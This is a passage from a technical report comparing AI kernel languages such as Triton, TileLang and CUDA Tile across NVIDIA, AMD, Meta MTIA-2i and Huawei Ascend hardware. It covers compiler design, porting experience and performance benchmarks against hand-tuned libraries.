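The project's developers sort its backends by maturity. TileLang had these as of November 2026:

| Support level | Backend | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | CUDA | NVIDIA GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell |
| Supported | ROCm/HIP | AMD's data-centre and consumer GPUs |
| Supported | Ascend | Huawei's Ascend 950 |
| Supported | Metal | Apple's own chips |
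| Experimental | LLVM | CPUs |
| Experimental | CuTe DSL | NVIDIA GPUs, through NVIDIA's Python version of CuTe |
| Experimental | WebGPU | Devices that run WebGPU, a web standard for GPU programs |
| Separate projects | Several | Huawei's Ascend A2 and A3, and chips from MetaX, Moore Threads, Hygon and Sunrise |

TileLang's supported backends receive different amounts of testing. The developers run automatic tests for AMD on an MI300X. TileLang can also generate code for the newer generation that includes the MI350X and MI355X, but the developers don't yet run automatic tests on it, so users of those chips are more likely to be the first to encounter a bug. The Ascend 950 backend dates only from September 2026, and users have to build it from source.

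The separate projects follow their own release schedules, so a kernel that uses a recent TileLang feature may not compile for a MetaX or Moore Threads chip until that chip's project supports the feature. TileLang is still in beta, and version 0.1.13, released in August 2026, removed several older functions. A company with many TileLang kernels has to allow time to update them for such changes.

In July 2026, the developers split TileLang into a shared core and separate dialects for CUDA, ROCm and Metal. The kernel at the start of this section uses only general operations, so it's a good candidate for running on all three. But TileLang also has `T.copy_cluster`, which sends a tile to several multiprocessors at once on recent NVIDIA chips. A programmer who uses it to speed up a kernel has to write another version of that step for AMD.

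## Carrying kernel languages to chips that are not GPUs

GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all run groups of threads, so their compilers can share many steps. Custom AI chips often have no such threads. Their programs send commands to specialised units that each process a whole block of numbers. Triton's GPU representation doesn't fit these chips because it records which thread holds each element. Triton and TileLang source code is easier to carry over because programmers write it in terms of blocks, but engineers still have to build most of a new compiler for it, as they have for Meta's MTIA-2i and Huawei's Ascend chips.

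### How MTIA-2i works without threads

MTIA-2i is Meta's second-generation AI chip, designed for inference. Zhu and colleagues describe an eight-by-eight grid of 64 processing elements. Each element has 384 KB of local memory, two small processor cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set, and several fixed-function units. The cores run the program and send commands to the units, which do most of the arithmetic and move the data.

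| Task | On a GPU | On MTIA-2i |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | Warps issue matrix instructions | A core sends a command to the matrix unit |
| Adding numbers or taking exponentials | Each thread handles its own elements | A vector unit processes a whole block |
| Fetching data | Threads load it, often through caches | The program requests a block transfer |
| Storing data on the chip | Registers, shared memory and caches | Circular buffers in local memory |
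| Keeping busy during delays | The scheduler switches to another warp | The cores send commands well ahead of time |

A circular buffer works like a queue. Suppose it has room for three slices of a matrix. The transfer unit writes the first slice and moves a write pointer forward. The matrix unit can then read that slice while the next two arrive. When the matrix unit finishes with the slice, a read pointer moves forward and frees the space for a fourth. A command that tries to read beyond the write pointer waits until the data arrives.

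This does the job of a barrier on a GPU, but the compiler has to determine when each pointer should move. That is harder when a kernel contains branches or nested loops. Meta's compiler divides the program into sections that read or write each buffer, then moves the pointers at the boundaries.

### A new compiler behind Triton's parser

Meta's engineers wrote the compiler from scratch because the existing GPU compiler didn't fit the chip, but they kept Triton's standard parser. Ordinary Triton kernels therefore still work as input, and the compiler can keep up with changes to the language. The compiler chooses a unit for each operation, assigns blocks to circular buffers and inserts the pointer updates. It then produces either LLVM's intermediate representation or readable C++, and Clang turns either one into machine code. Experts on the chip increasingly choose the C++ version, which they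 can edit before Clang compiles it.

Memory accesses were a particular problem. MTIA-2i's transfer unit can fetch a regular block given the starting address, the size of each dimension and the spacing between elements. Most Triton kernels instead give a separate address for every element, so the compiler has to recover the regular block from the arithmetic that produced the addresses. Meta used an open-source analysis from Microsoft's triton-shared project for this.

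The Triton matrix multiplication shown earlier computes the addresses for a slice of A from `rows[:, None] * K + ks[None, :]`. With 128 rows, 64 columns and K equal to 4096, there are 8,192 addresses, and the compiler can work out their pattern from the expression. `rows` is a run of 128 consecutive numbers, and multiplying it by K spaces the rows 4,096 elements apart. `ks` is a run of 64 consecutive numbers, so the elements within each row are adjacent. A starting address, two sizes and two spacings describe the whole slice, so the compiler can request it as a block transfer.

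The analysis fails on some common programming tricks. If the matrix has 1,000 rows, the last tile may extend 24 rows past its edge. Some programmers avoid a mask by taking each row number modulo 1,000, which sends those 24 rows back to rows 0 to 23. The addresses are all valid, but they no longer form one regular block. When the compiler can't recover a block, the RISC-V cores load the numbers individually. The result is correct, but the kernel uses much less of the memory bandwidth.

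Meta also changed the Triton code that TorchInductor generates. TorchInductor sometimes numbers all the elements of a two-dimensional region in a single sequence, then uses division and remainders to find each element's row and column. Meta's version loops over rows and columns and states the block's shape, which guarantees a block transfer.

Masks can still save work. If a kernel loads a row of 931 numbers into a block of 1,024 and adds them up, the compiler can use the mask to skip the other 93 places, and often doesn't need to fill them with zeros.

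Finally, the compiler has to divide the work among a fixed number of processing elements. In attention kernels for text generation, each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, so kernel instances for later rows take longer. Suppose two processing elements share eight instances, which take 1 to 8 units of time in order. If one element takes the first four and the other takes the last four, they need 10 and 26 units. In a zigzag order, one takes instances 1, 4, 5 and 8, the other takes 2, 3, 6 and 7, and both finish after 18 units. On one of Meta's production workloads, the zigzag order was up to 80% faster than assigning consecutive instances to each element.

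### Moving 16 GPU kernels to MTIA-2i

Meta ported 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA-2i to run more of its production models on the chip. The kernels ranged from data rearrangement to variants of attention. Eleven moved directly and were fast enough for the models that needed them. The other five required changes.

| Kernels | Problem on MTIA-2i | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Remainders in the address calculations prevented block transfers | Small edits, which also work on GPUs |
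| 1 | The chip handled inputs of mixed precision differently, and the result was too far off | An explicit type conversion |
| 2 | The kernels were too complex for the compiler to optimise well by itself | A rewrite with a different division of work and reuse of data |

The port also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed on GPUs. When a Triton kernel masks part of a load, the programmer can use the `other` argument to set the value of the masked elements. Several kernels left it out. Some GPU backends filled those elements with zeros, but MTIA-2i left whatever was already in memory. This caused wrong results, and in some cases the kernel used a leftover number as an index and read outside the matrix. Meta fixed the kernels and checked that they still worked on GPUs.

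Moving 11 of 16 kernels without changes is a good result for a chip so unlike a GPU. But Meta chose these kernels because it needed them, and "fast enough" is a lower standard than performance portability. The two kernels that needed rewriting also matter more if the most complex kernels take up much of a model's running time.

### Triton against expert C++ on MTIA-2i

Zhu and colleagues compared Triton kernels with C++ kernels that experts had tuned for Meta's MTIA-2i chip. Triton's matrix multiplications consistently reached more than 80% of the roofline limit and roughly matched the expert versions. However, they used commands that Meta had added to Triton for the chip, including one that uses special hardware to add partial results from neighbouring processing elements. The programmers also wrote several versions of the multiplication and a dispatcher that picks one for each matrix shape.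 The comparison shows that extended Triton can replace C++ on this chip, but not that a GPU kernel would run as fast if moved to it unchanged.

Another 17 less common operations generally ran about as fast in Triton as in C++. A few ran much faster in Triton because nobody had tuned the C++ versions for those uses. The attention test compared a single fused Triton kernel with a series of separate library kernels, so its speed-up is only weak evidence of how Triton compares with an expert's fused kernel.

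In a recommendation model, TorchInductor's generated kernels were 31% faster overall than the handwritten ones they replaced, mainly because of fusion. Each generated kernel combined an average of 3.9 PyTorch operations, which reduced memory reads and writes. The whole model's throughput rose by only 4%, because much of its time went to matrix multiplications and other work that TorchInductor left to existing kernels.

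Production use is stronger evidence than these benchmarks that Triton is practical on the chip. By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had deployed Triton kernels in about 60 types of models on MTIA-2i, three times as many as a quarter earlier. Across these models, Triton accounted for 50% of layers and 47% of execution time outside matrix multiplication. Triton's share of total running time could be quite different, because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in many models.

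### Ascend's matrix and vector cores

Huawei's Ascend chips have matrix cores (which Huawei calls cube cores) and separate vector cores for operations such as additions and exponentials. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 cube cores and found two vector cores for each. They measured the delay in reading memory as they launched more blocks of work at once. It was 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 fits a chip with 56 vector cores, where the last eight blocks wait for a second round.

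Chips in Huawei's 950 series differ in number of cores and amount of memory. A kernel that divides its work evenly among 56 vector cores may leave some cores idle on another variant, so a company may have to retune its kernels even if it stays with Huawei.

An attention kernel alternates between the two types of core. Cube cores multiply queries by keys to get scores, vector cores turn the scores into weights, and cube cores multiply the weights by the values. As the kernel works through a long text, it must also rescale its running result. If the vector cores fall behind, the much faster cube cores have to wait for them.

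*AMLA* (2025) reduces the computation needed for rescaling by using addition in place of multiplication. A floating-point number stores a power of two in its exponent, so multiplying the number by 8, for example, only requires adding 3 to the exponent. Together with overlapping data movement and arithmetic, this brought an attention kernel on the Ascend 910 to 614 trillion operations per second, or 86.8% of the chip's peak. The paper compares this with FlashMLA, DeepSeek's attention library, which reached 66.7% of peak on NVIDIA's H800. But the H800 has a higher peak, about 989 trillion operations per second, so FlashMLA was slightly faster, at about 660 trillion. A kernel language has to come close to *AMLA*'s performance to replace the work of specialists on Ascend hardware.

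### CANN and the languages above it

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes the Ascend C language for writing low-level kernels and the libraries and tools needed to run them. TileLang and Triton can serve as higher-level alternatives to Ascend C, but both still require CANN.

The TileLang project for Ascend became open source on 29 September 2025, according to SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend by tile-ai*. It keeps TileLang commands but maps them to different hardware operations. A `T.Parallel` loop, which a GPU compiler divides among threads, becomes vector instructions on Ascend. `T.Pipelined` still directs the compiler to overlap copying with arithmetic. The compiler also inserts synchronisation between operations and reuses a buffer's on-chip memory when the buffer is no longer needed.

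Kernels can also be compiled for Huawei's Ascend chips through AscendNPU IR, an intermediate representation designed for those chips. AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* describes the representation as part of the TileLang ecosystem. Triton programmers can use Triton-Ascend, but kernels with irregular addresses are likely to cause problems similar to those on MTIA-2i, because Ascend's cores also work best on regular blocks.

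Developers outside DeepSeek also use TileLang on Ascend. xLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a guide to writing TileLang kernels for Ascend. Programmers define a kernel in Python and list the parameter combinations to compile, and the main program picks the right compiled version at run time. In an example from CANN's *deepseek v4 flash tilelang and inductorAF*, the original version of one small operation took 30 microseconds, and two improved versions took 7.5 and 10. The original may have been slow, so these figures don't show how close the improved versions came to expert code.

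The maturity of CANN affects all of these languages. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, DeepSeek earlier gave up an attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, partly because of gaps in CANN. Shan and Patel now consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

### What DeepSeek released for Ascend

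In September 2025, DeepSeek published kernels for its V3.2 model's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the earlier text. The versions in its FlashMLA repository were written in CUDA for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It also published TileLang versions of the model's main new kernels, intended for research.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released open-source programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). They build on CANN, according to Uko (2026), in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Besides TileLang for Ascend, the release covered five libraries:

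- DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication
- DeepEP, for moving data between many chips
- FlashMLA, for sparse attention
- TileKernels, for vector calculations and memory operations
- DeepSelect, for filtering data

DeepSeek had already released a counterpart to each for NVIDIA's chips. It said that it now uses TileLang for most of the kernels that train its V4 models, and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a fast version for Ascend. It added that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). The announcement gave no figures for this and no comparison with NVIDIA's chips.

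DeepSeek said it wanted an alternative to CUDA partly because it considers TileLang easier to program. It also argued that an independent software ecosystem has to start with a general, simple language that can still reach the hardware's top speed. 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* describes TileLang as DeepSeek's answer to CUDA, but TileLang replaces only part of CUDA. On Ascend, it wraps Ascend C instructions, so users depend on Huawei's lower layers instead of NVIDIA's.

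The release also doesn't show how much kernel source the two kinds of chip share. codekk's *TileKernels* says the library has a second backend for Ascend, which it selects automatically when a program runs. Model builders can therefore use the same Python calls on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's engineers may have written different kernels behind those calls. DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP in separate repositories, which suggests that much of the code is specific to each chip.

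### What DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek published speeds for FlashMLA on the Ascend 950. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) gives the figures, in trillions of operations per second, from the September release and a November update.

| Stage | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, which processes the user's input | 410 (95% of the limit) | 425 (98.5%) |
| Decoding, which produces the answer token by token | 360 (83%) | 372 (86.1%) |

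Decoding is harder to speed up because the kernel has to read stored data for all the earlier tokens. FlashMLA stores this data as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory, and has to convert it to 16 bits before the cube cores can use it. The conversion can be too slow to keep the cube cores busy.

These are excellent shares of the limit, but all four percentages imply a limit of only about 432 trillion operations per second, less than a fifth of the B200's rated 16-bit speed. The figures are also DeepSeek's own, and the article doesn't say whether the Ascend kernels are written in TileLang or Ascend C. They are good evidence that the Ascend 950 can run attention efficiently, but much weaker evidence about TileLang.

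By December, DeepSeek was serving users on the chip. It published DeepInfer, the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend and also supports NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, but DeepSeek had already cached most of these, so the chips didn't have to process them all before producing the first token.

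### The cost of a backend

Zhu and colleagues don't say how much work Meta's compiler took, but their paper has 43 authors, which gives a rough idea of the scale even if many of them worked on it only part-time. Meta saved some effort by reusing Triton's parser, the MLIR framework, Microsoft's address analysis and Clang. It has since reused parts of the new compiler for another, lower-level kernel language.

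The total also includes a failed attempt, a language called KNYFE that Meta built for the chip before Triton. KNYFE gave programmers direct control of buffers and transfers, and its kernels matched expert C++ on matrix multiplication and less common operations. But only the most experienced programmers were comfortable with its unfamiliar syntax, and Meta abandoned it. Triton was slightly slower at its best, but far more people could use it, and they could bring their existing GPU kernels.

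A small chip company may not be able to afford such a project, and a new chip design can make part of the work obsolete. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026) presents ACT, a tool that generates the backend from an engineer's formal description of the chip's instructions. The backend is for XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX and TensorFlow frameworks.

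XLA first divides a large calculation into tiles. It might cut a 2,048 by 1,024 matrix into 16 by 64 tiles and pass the calculation for one tile to the backend, which chooses instructions for it. A conventional compiler rewrites a program step by step, and an early rewrite can rule out a better one later. ACT avoids this with equality saturation, which keeps many equivalent versions of the calculation and chooses among them at the end.

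One rewrite rule combines two selections from a list into one. For example, taking positions 10 to 20 of a list and then positions 2 to 5 of the result gives the same numbers as taking positions 12 to 15 of the original list. ACT uses more than 175 such rules from XLA and adds rules from the chip description that match parts of a calculation to the chip's instructions.

After choosing instructions, the backend has to fit their inputs and results into on-chip memory. It treats this as a constraint problem, in which two blocks of data can't occupy the same space while the program needs both. If it finds no solution, it can go back and try different instructions.

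Jain and colleagues generated backends for six designs, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's first TPU and Intel's AMX matrix instructions for CPUs. The code matched or outperformed existing compilers and expert-written libraries, with speed-ups of up to 6.88 times. On Trainium, ACT could compile 2.3 times as many of the test calculations as Amazon's compiler. Compilation was fast, taking about half a second for a calculation with 390 operations.

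ACT reduces one large part of the work, but it doesn't yet help Triton or TileLang directly, because its backends accept only XLA's representation. XLA still has to choose which operations to combine and how large to make the tiles. Engineers still have to write the driver and the software for communication between chips, and check that the chip description is right. A mistake in the description of an instruction can produce wrong code in every kernel that uses that instruction. If a chip has undocumented instructions, an outside developer would first have to work out what they do, as Stapleton did for NVIDIA's GB10.

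## Speed against hand-tuned code on NVIDIA GPUs

Kernel languages face their hardest competition on NVIDIA chips, because NVIDIA's engineers have tuned cuBLAS and cuDNN for years and outside specialists usually write their fastest attention kernels for NVIDIA first. Triton and TileLang run almost as fast as this hand-tuned code on some chips and matrix shapes. But on the B200, NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chip, ordinary Triton code is much slower than the best alternatives.

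### Triton against cuBLAS

*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) reports timings for matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA chips. The H100 NVL is a data-centre chip from the Hopper generation. The B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation-class card, are from the newer Blackwell generation. The tests used Triton 3.3.1 with CUDA 12.6 on the H100, and Triton 3.4.0 with CUDA 12.8 on the other two. All the numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and Triton's autotuner chose from 18 combinations of settings.

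For square matrices, these were Triton's speeds as a share of cuBLAS's:

| Matrix size | H100 NVL | RTX PRO 6000 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| 8192 | 76% | 101% | 62% |
| 12288 | 86% | 100% | 64% |
| 16384 | 87% | 100% | 67% |

On an H100, Triton is almost as fast as hand-tuned code at the 4096 size but a quarter slower at 8192, so testing only the smaller size would miss the gap. The study has no profiler measurements, so the cause is unclear. It may be the order in which the kernel assigns tiles, which matters more when the matrices are much larger than the L2 cache.

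On the B200, cuBLAS peaked at 1,672 trillion operations per second, or 74% of the chip's rated maximum. Triton reached 1,033 trillion, or 46%, at the same matrix size. It did slightly worse on the non-square matrices from the feed-forward layers of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, reaching 59% to 66% of cuBLAS's speed. The study's summary gives Triton's range across all chips as 62% to 101%, but that range covers only the square matrices.

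Yadav and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA hasn't fully tuned cuBLAS for the RTX PRO 6000, which may partly explain why Triton matched it there. With FP16, a different 16-bit format, Triton beat cuBLAS on that chip by 22%.

The researchers also hand-wrote a 123-line matrix multiplication in CUDA C++ using WMMA, an older NVIDIA interface to the matrix units. It reached only 12% to 13% of cuBLAS's speed on the B200. Triton's 53-line kernel was at least five times as fast as the hand-written one. *TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that WMMA gives each matrix instruction to a single warp, whereas Hopper's newer instructions need four warps and Blackwell's need a pair of thread blocks. Hand-written code is therefore a demanding baseline only if its programmer knows the chip and uses its newest instructions. Most CUDA programmers would probably get faster code from Triton than from their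 own first attempt.

### Attention kernels and an outdated baseline

Yadav and colleagues also timed kernels for causal attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. They used a batch of eight sequences and 32 attention heads of width 128. The main baseline was FlashAttention-2, a widely used hand-tuned CUDA kernel. CUDA Tile, NVIDIA's own tile language, didn't run on the H100. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

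| Chip | Kernel | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | FlashAttention-2 | 165 | 223 | 253 | 262 | 273 |
| H100 NVL | Triton | 168 | 194 | 222 | 247 | 259 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | FlashAttention-2 | 177 | 227 | 293 | 335 | 349 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Triton | 161 | 202 | 253 | 288 | 303 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | CUDA Tile | 88 | 127 | 158 | 179 | 191 |
| B200 | FlashAttention-2 | 207 | 297 | 362 | 401 | 422 |
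| B200 | Triton | 235 | 363 | 462 | 526 | 562 |
| B200 | CUDA Tile | 406 | 670 | 887 | 1,007 | 1,001 |

Triton was usually 5% to 14% slower than FlashAttention-2 on the first two chips and up to 33% faster on the B200. CUDA Tile was about 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200. FlashAttention-2 is older than the B200 and doesn't use its new hardware, so the B200 results don't show that high-level languages beat code hand-tuned for that chip.

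FlashAttention-4, which specialists designed for Blackwell, is a fairer comparison. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, measured it at 1,244 trillion operations per second on a B200, also with causal attention, 4,096 tokens and a batch of eight, but with 16 heads. Triton's 526 is 42% of that figure, and CUDA Tile's 1,007 is 81%. This comparison is rough because the results come from two laboratories, but the *FlashAttention-4* paper reports a speed-up of up to 2.4 times over Triton, which is the same ratio.

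Yadav and colleagues' figures for cuDNN look too low. They recorded 163 trillion operations per second on the B200 at 4,096 tokens. On a different attention workload, Stashuk and colleagues report an average of 960 trillion for cuDNN, within 3% of FlashAttention-4. The low figure may come from the way Yadav and colleagues called cuDNN through PyTorch.

Stashuk and colleagues wrote an attention kernel in TLX, Meta's extension of Triton. They compiled it with a Meta build of Triton 3.8.0 and compared it with FlashAttention-4 on a B200 running at 1,000 watts. The 24 test cases ranged from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

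| Pass | FlashAttention-4 | TLX kernel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense forward | 1,508 | 1,705 | +13.0% |
| Dense backward | 1,164 | 1,285 | +10.4% |
| Causal forward | 1,187 | 1,169 | −1.5% |
| Causal backward | 948 | 1,024 | +8.0% |
| All 24 cases | 1,185 | 1,272 | +7.3% |

Part of the gain comes from a change in the mathematics. An attention kernel normally subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers in range, and rescales its running result whenever a larger score appears. For dense attention, the TLX kernel instead subtracts a fixed number throughout. This number cancels out in the final division, so the kernel never has to rescale.

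The kernel also approximates the exponentials, which reduces precision somewhat. In dense attention, the largest relative error in one of the three gradients was about 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Some extreme scores would also produce invalid results, so users must keep scores within range or switch to a slower method. Stashuk and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the languages, and plan to apply the same ideas to FlashAttention-4.

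For less common kinds of attention, a Triton kernel can be faster than a vendor library because the library wasn't designed for them. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training a model with sparse attention on Blackwell. The cuDNN kernels were written for the data layout of DeepSeek's models, so the engineers had to pad their own data to fit. A Triton kernel written for the model's actual layout was 1.58 times as fast as cuDNN with 16,000 tokens and 1.34 times as fast with 64,000. For the slowest part of the backward pass, the engineers later wrote a kernel in CuTe DSL, NVIDIA's lower-level Python language, that took 46.7 milliseconds, compared with 76.5 for their best Triton version.

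### TileLang against vendor libraries and FlashAttention-3

TileLang's main published results are older. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues compared TileLang's matrix multiplications with those of NVIDIA's library and Triton, using CUDA 12.4 on the H100. The larger test matrices had 4,096 or 8,192 rows, and their other dimensions ranged from 1,024 to 28,672.

| Chip | Speed relative to NVIDIA's library | Speed relative to Triton |
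|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| A100 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Combining the two H100 figures puts Triton at about 88% of cuBLAS's speed, within the range that Yadav and colleagues later found. Part of TileLang's speed came from NVIDIA's CUTLASS, which `T.gemm` still called at the time.

On the H100, TileLang's attention kernel averaged 1.36 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, the version that specialists wrote for Hopper GPUs. The five listed tests all used a batch size of one, with sequences of 512 tokens (two tests), 1,024 (two) and 4,096 (one). With 32 heads, causal attention over 512 tokens takes about two billion operations, which an H100 could finish in a few microseconds at full speed. At that size, start-up time and uneven division of work can easily matter more than the main calculation. Wang and colleagues attribute TileLang's lead to FlashAttention-3's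 fixed tile sizes, which suit short sequences poorly. They say the two kernels were close at 8,000 tokens, so near parity is a better guide for long sequences than the 1.36 average.

For multi-head latent attention, TileLang reached up to 98% of the speed of DeepSeek's hand-tuned FlashMLA, with about 70 lines of Python. This may be the paper's strongest result for TileLang, since the baseline was good and the kernel was hard to write, but 98% is a best case. According to a third-party summary of the group's later ICLR paper (Wang and colleagues), TileLang ran at 841 times the speed of PyTorch's version and FlashMLA at 1,040 times, which puts TileLang at about 81% of FlashMLA's speed.

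### Where large speed-ups come from

The abstract of the ICLR paper by Wang and colleagues claims a speed-up of up to five times over Triton on the H100. "Up to" describes the most favourable test, and here one kind of kernel accounts for nearly all of the effect. The third-party summary breaks the H100 results down by kernel, and gives an even higher maximum than the abstract:

| Kernel | TileLang's speed relative to Triton |
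|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 1.08 to 1.43 |
| Standard attention | 1.08 to 1.58 |
| Convolution | 1.10 to 1.97 |
| Sparse attention | 1.16 to 1.97 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.06 to 10.59 |

The average over all the tests was 3.02 times Triton's speed, although most kinds of kernel never reached twice its speed. A company whose models use standard attention should expect a gain nearer 30% than 200%. The Triton kernel for latent attention was also a weak baseline, running at about 14% of FlashMLA's speed. Better Triton code might have closed some of that gap. In *FlashNext-RL*, for example, switching a Triton kernel to Hopper-style tile copies cut its time from 97 to 76.5 milliseconds.

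Weak baselines can produce much larger speed-ups. The 2025 TileLang paper reports a speed-up of 1,075.9 times over PyTorch for latent attention, mostly because the PyTorch version suited the chip so badly. It also reports that TileLang was up to 7.65 times as fast as cuBLAS on an A100, but TileLang used 2-bit weights in that comparison and cuBLAS used 16-bit weights. When memory bandwidth limits a kernel, loading an eighth of the weight data could alone make it almost eight times as fast. TileLang was on average 4% faster than Marlin, a hand-tuned library for 4-bit weights.

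A strong baseline may not be the fastest one available. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, first compares new attention kernels with open-source ones, then adds cuDNN to the comparison. Adding cuDNN reduced the new kernels' speed-ups, especially on Blackwell, because it was the fastest existing option in 92 of 124 cases there and in 54 of 182 on Hopper.

The timing method also matters, particularly for short kernels. One set of kernels in the same paper ran at nearly the same speed as FlashAttention-4 but appeared to be twice as fast. Each call took only 50 to 100 microseconds, and most of the apparent difference came from the Python code that launches FlashAttention-4. Launch time does delay users, but a developer can reduce it without rewriting the kernel.

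Power limits and test shapes also affect the results. In Stashuk and colleagues' main test, on a B200 at 1,000 watts, FlashAttention-4 averaged 1,508 trillion operations per second for dense attention. It averaged 988 in another test they report, which used a different B200, a 750-watt limit and different shapes. That difference of about a third is larger than many of the gaps between languages.

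### What hand-written PTX adds

Hand-written PTX lets a programmer choose the exact instruction, which can greatly affect speed. On the RTX 3090, for example, some 8-bit instructions have 16 times the throughput of others. But published kernels usually combine new instructions with a new algorithm and schedule, so their speed-ups don't show how much the PTX contributed.

The TLX attention kernel, for example, computes two exponentials at once with packed multiply-add and integer operations, which correspond to specific PTX instructions, to avoid the chip's slower exponential unit. Dense forward attention ran 13% faster than FlashAttention-4, but that figure also includes the fixed subtraction and better scheduling, and Stashuk and colleagues haven't timed each change separately. TileLang's kernels for compressed weights combine PTX conversion instructions with special data layouts, so their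 speed is also hard to attribute to either one.

Two measurements put an upper bound on what further tuning could gain. A profile of the TLX kernel at 8,192 tokens showed the matrix units active for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so even perfect low-level code could raise its speed by only about 3.7% unless the matrix work were reduced or the clock speed raised. In the *FlashNext-RL* kernel, gathering the data takes about 41 milliseconds by itself and the matrix arithmetic takes about 40. The CuTe DSL version overlaps the two and finishes in 46.7 milliseconds, so perfect overlap would save at most 12% of its time.

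The larger gain in that project, a 1.63x speedup over tuned Triton, came from rewriting the kernel in CuTe DSL, which gives more control over the hardware but still uses NVIDIA's compiler. For a team with a slow Triton kernel, better control of data movement and scheduling is therefore a more promising first step than rewriting individual instructions in PTX.

### What a slower kernel costs a whole model

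Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a model's running time, and a new kernel runs at 70% of the old one's speed. The rest of the model doesn't change. If f is the share of time spent on matrix multiplication and s is the new kernel's relative speed, the new running time is

(1 − f) + f/s = 0.4 + 0.6/0.7 = 1.26.

The model takes 26% longer, and each chip does about 20% less work in the same time. If "30% slower" instead means that each multiplication takes 30% longer, the model takes 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.18 times as long, an increase of 18%. Papers use both meanings, so a buyer needs to check which one applies.

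The same formula turns the measured gaps between Triton and cuBLAS into extra hardware:

| Matrix multiplication speed | Where Triton had this result | Extra running time | Chips needed to replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of cuBLAS | H100, size 4096 | 1% | 1,010 |
| 76% | H100, size 8192 | 19% | 1,190 |
| 70% | B200, size 4096 | 26% | 1,260 |
| 62% | B200, size 8192 | 37% | 1,370 |

At these rates, a company with a large B200 cluster could justify paying several engineers to close the gap. Most NVIDIA users can avoid it, because PyTorch can call cuBLAS for ordinary matrix multiplications and use Triton for the rest. The gap affects teams that want to use the same Triton multiplication kernel on every chip, or that need to fuse the multiplication with other operations in a way cuBLAS doesn't support.

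Fusion can offset some of the loss by removing other work. If matrix multiplication runs at 70% of cuBLAS's speed, fusion would have to eliminate nearly two-thirds of the rest of the model's running time to make up for the slowdown, compared with a sixth at 90%.

A large slowdown in a smaller part of the model can add just as much to the total running time. If attention takes 15% of the time with FlashAttention-4, replacing FlashAttention-4 with a kernel that runs at 42% of its speed makes the whole model take about 20% longer.

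The effect also depends on whether the model is processing input or generating text. Yadav and colleagues tested four layers of the size used in LLaMA-7B. On the B200, with a batch of one, the layers processed input 2.2 times as fast with FlashAttention-2 as with unfused attention. When they generated text one token at a time, with a batch of 32, the speeds of three fused set-ups were within about 1% of each other. Memory bandwidth limited all three, so a faster attention kernel would have made little difference.

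### How the gaps change after a new chip appears

Triton lags furthest behind the best code soon after NVIDIA changes how its matrix units work. Guan and colleagues trace this to Triton's reliance on its compiler to divide work among warps. When a new chip needs a different division, Triton users have to wait for compiler engineers to automate it, whereas programmers using a lower-level language can write it themselves as soon as the chip's documentation is available.

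The tests fit this explanation. On the H100, which had been on the market for years, Triton's matrix multiplications reached 76% to 98% of cuBLAS's speed. On the newer B200 they reached at most 70%, and Triton's attention kernel ran at less than half the speed of FlashAttention-4. The age of the design isn't the only factor, since Triton matched cuBLAS on the RTX PRO 6000, which is also a Blackwell GPU. Results for NVIDIA's own compiler also varied between chips. CUDA Tile's attention kernel ran at 251% of FlashAttention-2's speed on the B200 but at 53% on the RTX PRO 6000. Yadav and colleagues attribute this difference partly to NVIDIA concentrating on the data-centre chip.

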